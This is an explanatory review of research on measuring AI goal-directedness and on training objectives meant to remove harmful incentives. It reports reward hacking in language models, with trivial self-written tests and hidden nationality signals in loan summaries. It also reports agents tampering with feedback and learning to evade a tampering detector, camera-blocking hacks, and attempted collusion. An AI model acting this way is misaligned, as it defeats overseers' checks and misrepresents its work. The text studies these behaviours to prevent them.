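*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a policy is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The difficulty is saying what behaviour a goal predicts without assuming that the system pursues it perfectly.

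Their answer is to consider every level of expected utility that some policy can attain. For each level, they find the most random policy that attains it, because that policy adds the fewest assumptions beyond the level of success. The result is a family of predictions running from the worst possible policy, through completely random behaviour, to the best. They call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*:

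MEG(π) = **max over the family** of the average, under π, of [log (probability the prediction gives to the action) − log (probability a random guess gives to it)]

When there are several decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The score is 0 for a policy that chooses completely at random, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of options, which is 0.69 for a choice between two.

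In the icy maze, a policy is fully described by how often the mouse goes right, so only one policy gives each level of expected utility. The best predictor of a mouse that goes right 80% of the time is a policy that does the same. Its predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69, and one that flips a coin scores 0.

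A mouse that always goes left also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that consistently avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by accident as consistently finding it. They also describe a signed version of the score, which is negative for any policy that does worse than chance, so this mouse would score −0.69.

In this maze, the score measures only how consistently the mouse chooses one side. The clockwork mouse that can only turn right scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that wants cheese. The next table adds versions in which the mouse sees where the cheese is before choosing. The last column uses the cheese probabilities from MacDermott and colleagues' example, and the remaining figures are calculated from their definition.

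| Mouse | Hidden cheese, on the right 90% of the time | Visible cheese, on the right 90% of the time | Visible cheese, equally often on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always heads for visible cheese | Not possible | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The score separates the clockwork mouse from the cheese-seeker only when the situations lead them to behave differently, and it does so best when the cheese is equally often on each side. If the cheese is on the right 99% of the time, the clockwork mouse scores 0.64, close to the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score applies only to the distribution of situations used to measure it. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ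 and take them into different parts of the environment.

### What the score adds to expected utility

For a known utility function, the score depends on the policy only through its expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues compute the score by gradually raising an assumed level of rationality, starting from random behaviour. At each level, the prediction improves at a rate equal to the policy's expected utility minus that of the predicting policy.

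Two policies that earn the same on average in the same environment therefore get the same score, even if they behave very differently. For example, if a mouse can see the cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time, it scores 0.37 by always going right. It gets the same score by going to the cheese 90% of the time and making a random mistake otherwise.

The score still provides information that expected utility alone doesn't, because it accounts for how easily a policy could have done well by chance. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score fell as the task became easier, because doing well was weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. In a second experiment, they made the policy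 choose at random more and more often, and the score fell towards 0.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant leaves the goal-directedness score unchanged, so the score doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Suppose a recommender has two posts to choose from and always shows the neutral one. On the signed version of the score, it gets −0.69 for clicks, the lowest possible value, even though it loses only five clicks in a hundred. It would get the same score if it lost one in a million. Goal-directedness therefore can't replace regret as a measure of how much pressure training puts on a policy.

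### When nobody knows the utility

An auditor may suspect that a recommender influences its users but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of *target variables*, consider every utility function defined on them, and take the highest score. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three kinds of utility function to consider: those that assign more utility to getting it, those that assign more to not getting it, and those that assign the same to both.

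The measure can miss a goal if the targets leave out a relevant variable. When the cheese is visible and equally often on each side, a mouse that always heads for it scores 0 if the only target is its own position, because it ends up on the right as often as on the left. It scores 0.69 if the targets also include the location of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a set of variables blocks every connection between the decisions and a later target, the policy scores at least as high for that set as for the target. An auditor can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal in variables that the policy affects sooner.

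The choice of targets can also make a policy appear to have a goal that it doesn't have. Any policy that doesn't randomise gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The same problem arises with a side effect that closely follows the action. If the polarising post always keeps users awake, a recommender that always shows it scores 0.69 for keeping them awake, even if sleep has no effect on clicks. The instrumental control incentive excludes that case.

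In CliffWorld, MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function. For the enlarged goals, the score for this function stayed higher than the score for the true reward, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were goals. The search may miss the best fit when a neural network represents the utility, so the score it finds is in general only a lower bound. The method also requires running other policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be intractable for large systems.

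### Separating willingness from capability in language models

A score based on success reflects skill as much as purpose. A mouse that wants the cheese but often misjudges where it is will score much like one that hardly cares about it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to remove this ambiguity by taking a model's capabilities into account. It argues that goal-directedness is a model's willingness to use its capabilities, and that task performance mostly reflects whether the model has them.

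For example, suppose a model can read any single price from a catalogue correctly, but when someone asks for the cheapest of ten items, it checks four and names the cheapest of those. It will be right about 40% of the time. A model that used its price-reading ability fully would always be right, so the low score isn't due to poor reading. (The example is invented.)

The evaluation tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, each of which requires a model to combine several capabilities. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed. They date from early 2025 or before, and laboratories have since trained newer models to work on much longer tasks, so the result may not apply to current systems.

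Separating ability from willingness this way assumes that a model which can perform each step can also combine them. The model with the catalogue may have lost track after four items, which would be a failure of memory or planning rather than willingness. A tester could check by asking it to list all ten prices before answering. If it can't list them, the original result is weak evidence about its goals.

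A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), treats capability as a confounder for the same reason and begins with standard capability tests. It then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, and it handled tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But its behaviour was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

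The study also trains *probes*, simple models that try to read information from an agent's internal activations, to see whether goal-relevant information is present before and after the agent reasons. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that looking inside a network might reveal targets that an outside observer wouldn't think to test. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the agent may not be acting on it. The distractor result is harder to explain away, because a capable agent that pursued only its assigned goal would have no reason to respond to irrelevant cues.

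### Does an installed incentive change behaviour?

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes giving a personal assistant an incentive and measuring its response, rather than trying to identify a policy's goal. The incentives are quantities that the surrounding software controls, such as the assistant's computing budget, its permissions and how often someone checks its work. These are meant to depend on how well the assistant has performed.

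The paper argues that such an incentive must change what the agent can do or what it gains by doing it. Under Proposition 1, if neither changes, an agent that maximises expected utility takes the same action. This assumes that the agent's beliefs also stay the same, a condition missing from the proposition. Even then, the proof shows only that the set of best actions is unchanged, so an agent with several best actions might switch between them. The proposition also doesn't cover agents that don't optimise, and the paper accepts that wording alone can affect language models.

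The proposed measure is *elasticity*, the percentage change in return on investment divided by the percentage change in the incentive. Return on investment is the value of completed tasks divided by the resources used. Checking work more often uses more resources, so it can lower the return even if the agent behaves as before. A non-zero elasticity therefore does not show that the agent has responded to the incentive.

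The main experiment with language models ran 60 tasks under four conditions, for 240 runs in total. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half used a fixed set-up and half used what the paper calls a runtime allocation policy:

| | Fixed set-up | Allocation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro for three of the four kinds of task |
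| Thinking budget | 1,200 tokens | 3,000 tokens when using Kimi |
| Attempts | One | A second attempt, with feedback, after a failure |
| Success, neutral prompt | 90% | 100% |
| Success, prompt about bonuses | 87% | 100% |

The allocation policy did better by giving most of the work to a different model, with more time to think and a second attempt. No single agent could notice an incentive and change its behaviour. The result shows that more resources solve more tasks, at 4.8 times the cost. The paper says that the experiment doesn't test its full mechanism, but the abstract presents the result as support for allocation as an incentive.

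The evidence that wording makes no difference is also weak. Three of the four kinds of task were at or near 100% success in every condition, which left 15 scheduling tasks where a prompt could have helped. With the fixed set-up, the models solved 60% of these with the neutral prompt and 53% with the prompt about bonuses, a difference of one task. The abstract gives p = 0.008 for the improvement from 60% to 100% on scheduling, but the body of the paper gives that value for a different comparison, across all 60 tasks with the prompt about bonuses.

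The paper also includes a simulation in which the agent chooses its effort by maximising a formula that contains the incentives, so the simulation assumes that the agent responds to them. Even so, changing the bonus, the base pay or the value of long service had no detectable effect on the return. Changing the agent's permissions, memory or thinking time did affect the return, but an agent that loses access to a tool does worse whatever its goal is.

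A more direct test would keep the model, budget and number of attempts the same and change only the rule that links results in one round to resources in the next. The model would need to know the rule and take part in enough rounds for the rule to matter. The tester would then compare the model's behavior under each rule, such as how often it checks its work, before looking at return on investment.

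### What measurement gives up

In their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues distinguish auditing a fixed model from evaluating a training procedure. Neither can replace the other. An audit can reveal that a trained grade predictor responds to gender even though its objective gives it no incentive to. But if the university retrains the predictor on new data, the designer must repeat the audit, whereas the conclusion drawn from the causal diagram still holds as long as the diagram remains accurate.

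The other main difference is timing. An analyst can draw the diagram for a recommender before anyone has written the code, when the objective is still easy to change. Nobody can measure the recommender's intentions or goal-directedness until it exists, and the company may have already paid for the training run by then.

Measurements also depend on someone thinking of the right situations. More trials of the standard CoinRun game would not have exposed the agents that ignored the coin.

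Even when the tests include the right situations, rare behaviour takes many trials to find. If a tester tries 3,000 situations at random and never sees the recommender do something harmful, they can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about one in 1,000 such situations. A recommender that shows a million posts a day could still do it nearly a thousand times a day.

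## Testing systems redesigned to remove an incentive

Designers often use an incentive analysis to choose a training objective. If the diagram shows an unwanted path to utility, they can change the objective to cut that path, train the system and check what it does. If the trained system never shows the unwanted behavior, the new objective may have removed the incentive, but it may also be that the learner was too weak to find the unwanted strategy or that the test included no opportunity to use it.

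To tell these explanations apart, a tester can train the same learner on the original objective, in the same environment and for the same length of time. If this learner finds the unwanted strategy, the strategy was available and within its ability, so the new objective is probably why the redesigned system doesn't use it. If this learner doesn't find it, the redesigned system's good behaviour is no evidence that the redesign worked.

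The tester also has to check how well the redesigned system does its intended task, because the new objective may be so hard to learn from that the system learns almost nothing, good or bad. Researchers have made this comparison, with varying thoroughness, for three redesigns.

### Scoring clicks with opinion held fixed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding a system only for effects that bypass some protected part of its environment. The designer chooses the protected part Z and a default action. The score of an action *a* is then

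E[U under *a*, with Z as it would be under the default action]

This training objective is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. In the recommender example, Z is the user's opinion and the default is the neutral post. The polarising post scores 0.55, its click rate when the user's opinion has not shifted. The neutral post scores 0.60, so the system chooses it and the company loses five clicks in a hundred.

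Computing this score is harder than counting clicks. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects extend over several time steps, experiments generally can't identify them, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. They suggest three ways to estimate Z: simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z changes naturally, or freeze Z at an earlier value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly. (A click model fitted to users whom the recommender has already influenced can fail in a similar way.)

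The first example is a small decision problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, while the short route earns 10 but is blocked by a person. An optimal agent with the ordinary objective pushes the person into a river and collects 10. When the person's position is protected, the optimal agent takes the long route and collects 1, so good behaviour reduces the measured reward by nine-tenths.

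If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the redesigned agent takes the short way. When it has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the clear path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The redesigned objective gives the agent no incentive to push the person in, or to avoid doing so by accident.

The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender with population-based training. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which recommenders the outer loop copies, calculating it as if users' interests had followed a baseline. Across 100 random seeds, users' interests drifted less than with the ordinary score. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. All three ways of estimating the baseline gave similar results.

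The comparison with the ordinary score supports the incentive explanation. The same learners produced more drift when the outer loop rewarded it, so they could produce it in that environment. The similar accuracy makes it unlikely that the redesign reduced drift by making the recommenders worse at recommending.

An earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, *context swapping*, shows how a weak learner can mislead a tester. It moves recommenders between groups of users so that none benefits for long from its own influence. In the 2022 experiment, context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased. A tester who stopped early would have overestimated how well it worked.

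### Influence that remains as a side effect

Protecting users' interests slowed the drift but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing users the same topics.

A path-specific objective gives the same score to two posts that differ only in their effect on opinion. Because the objective doesn't penalise that effect, the system may still choose a post that shifts opinions if that post scores higher for other reasons.

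Suppose a hypothetical recommender chooses among 100 posts, 30 of which shift opinions and gain 0.10 in click probability by doing so. Suppose also that the posts' click rates with opinion held fixed are unrelated to whether they shift opinions. Under the path-specific objective, the chance that the best post is one of the 30 is 30%. Under the ordinary objective, the chance is higher, and it is 100% if the fixed-opinion click rates all lie within 0.10 of each other. Removing the incentive therefore lowers the chance that the best post shifts opinions to the 30% expected by coincidence, but doesn't eliminate it.

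The outcome can be worse if the qualities that attract clicks also shift opinions. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who, given their current worldview, would be most interested in content that would radicalise them.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of an environment *stable* if effects that nobody is aiming for are unlikely to do harm, and says its method provides safety only for stable parts. It compares them to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure but withstands random fumbling. It suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. A single counterexample can disprove stability, but the paper says it has no good way to prove it.

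If a designer needs opinions to stay where they are, the objective has to penalise changes in opinion, which brings back a control incentive.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

A different redesign deals with agents that can interfere with their own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train agents on *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action. The score already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so only the current step's approval is needed for training.

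Normally, the agent takes an action and receives the score for that action. An action that interferes with the scoring can therefore raise its own score. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback.

Suppose working deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the system records. With ordinary approval, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, a question about working receives 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and a question about tampering receives 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working still averages 1 point more than tampering, as it should, and this difference stays the same however often the agent tampers.

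The proof for policy gradients follows the same reasoning. The corruption depends on the action the agent took, which is independent of the action it asked about, so on average the corruption cancels out of the update. It cancels only if, in any given situation, the corruption adds the same amount to every answer. If tampering instead raised the score to 10 only for questions about tampering, those questions would average 5 and questions about working would average 1, so training would favour tampering. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

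Experiments with the method used deep neural networks in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change the recorded feedback by pushing a block. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
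|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on feedback that can't be corrupted | 6% | 14.8 |

The 78% in the first row shows that tampering is possible in the environment and that a deep learner can find it. But ordinary reinforcement learning also differs from decoupled approval in its feedback and horizon, so it is a poor control for the effect of decoupling. A better control is the same algorithm without decoupling. Adding decoupling reduces tampering from 18% to 6% for policy gradients and from 26% to 12% for Q-learning. True returns rise slightly in both cases, so the decoupled agents were not simply worse learners.

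Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from training on approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they met the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for the blocks.

The agent in the last row gains nothing from moving the blocks, but 6% of its episodes still count as tampering, so this is the baseline for accidents. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval also tampers in 6% of episodes, as we would expect if the incentive is gone. The Q-learning agent tampers more often, possibly because a correction that the method needs works less well with neural networks. Each figure averages only two training runs, although for the approval-based agents the runs differed by less than three percentage points.

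The policy-gradient agent's return is about 7% below that of the agent with incorruptible feedback. The gap would probably be larger in practice, because the approval scores came from a network that had already trained on the true rewards, and human supervisors would be slower and less accurate.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy of penalising tampering whenever a detector flagged it. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46% of all episodes. Testing the detector on an existing agent had not shown how an agent would behave once the detector was part of its objective.

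Farquhar and colleagues (2022) interpret decoupled approval as a path-specific objective, with the feedback mechanism as the protected part of the environment. Uesato and colleagues instead analyse what each algorithm converges to, and find that Q-learning can converge to tampering, even with the same feedback, if it omits a correction for how often the agent asks for feedback on each action. A diagram of the objective alone would not show this, and the same was true for some of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt studied.

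### Training each step separately

The most recent of the three redesigns, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), has also been tested on language models. It addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action helps set up an undeserved reward later (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). MONA trains each action only on the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards that actually arrive at later steps do not affect the training of earlier actions.

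The case for MONA rests partly on causal influence diagrams. One theorem states that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the state its action immediately produces and the rewards for that step. The proof only checks for directed paths, so for ordinary training it shows that the diagram admits these incentives, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that the agent has them.

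The claim about MONA is better supported because the diagram has no path from an action through later states to that action's utility. The claim therefore holds for trained policies as well as optimal ones, provided that approval doesn't depend on later outcomes, as the diagram assumes. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

In an appendix headed "No Guarantees", Farquhar and colleagues note that a perfectly optimised MONA agent could still carry out a multi-step hack if the first step scored well for other reasons. They think an agent is much less likely to reach a hack this way than by optimising for it, but they don't prove this, so their argument depends largely on the experiments.

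In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA version earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both results held across ten runs.

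The model in the experiment was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

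MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary version scored well above that by making its summaries sound more favourable for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary version's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed. The designers wanted MONA's lower measured reward, because the rest of the available reward came from discrimination.

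A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, so the hidden signal looked like an attempt to evade the monitor. But the results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, reports that the hidden signal appears without monitoring pressure, and speculates that the model's regular safety training is responsible. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding the final decision can produce a hidden signal, but not that monitoring caused the model to hide it.

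### How well the MONA tests rule out other explanations

In both language-model experiments, the two versions started from the same model and received the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first. The ordinarily trained version found the hack in both experiments, so the model was capable of it. Farquhar and colleagues also report that both versions tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA version didn't behave well merely because it never came across them.

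A further test used a grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect a second reward. MONA training started from a policy that always did this. It removed the hack and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. A failure to discover the hack can't explain this result, because the starting policy already used it.

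In another test, the researchers restored the path that MONA is meant to remove. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval score. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but the summaries again carried information about nationality, because their tone influenced the frozen model. A corrected diagram has a path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to approval. The hack disappeared when the researchers removed this path and returned when they restored it, which is good evidence that the incentive was responsible.

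In one experiment, which Farquhar and colleagues describe in an appendix, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and expected MONA to keep them competing, but both methods produced competition. The agents given ordinary training tried several ways of coordinating, and some increased their rewards, but none lasted. If the researchers had trained only the MONA agents, they might have credited MONA with preventing collusion.

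The other tests cover only hacks that need more than one step. In the programming task, a model could also look at the expected answers and write them directly into its code. This takes a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern AI agents often cheat, including by hard-coding solutions to automated tests.

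A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. The paper's example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which strong players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

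### A follow-up with learned approval

A limited search found one attempt to reproduce and extend these results, an independent preprint titled *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), which uses the grid world with the camera. Heath reran the simpler version, which stores its estimates in a table. For the neural-network version, he checked the original researchers' released results without repeating their full training runs. In those results, the agent given ordinary training hacks in 91.5% of episodes and does the task as intended in 7.7%, while the agent trained with MONA hacks in none and does the task as intended in 99.9%.

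The original grid-world experiments calculated approval from a policy that already behaved perfectly. Heath instead learned approval from data, using one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking. The best run never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in the rest.

Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the settings had only one run. A better control would be ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps, but the paper's main comparison uses the original million-step results. If ordinary training doesn't lead to hacking after 1,536 steps either, the absence of hacking shows only that training was too short. A run of the same length with the original, perfect approval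 would also help explain the poor performance. If that agent learned the task, the learned approval would be the likely cause.
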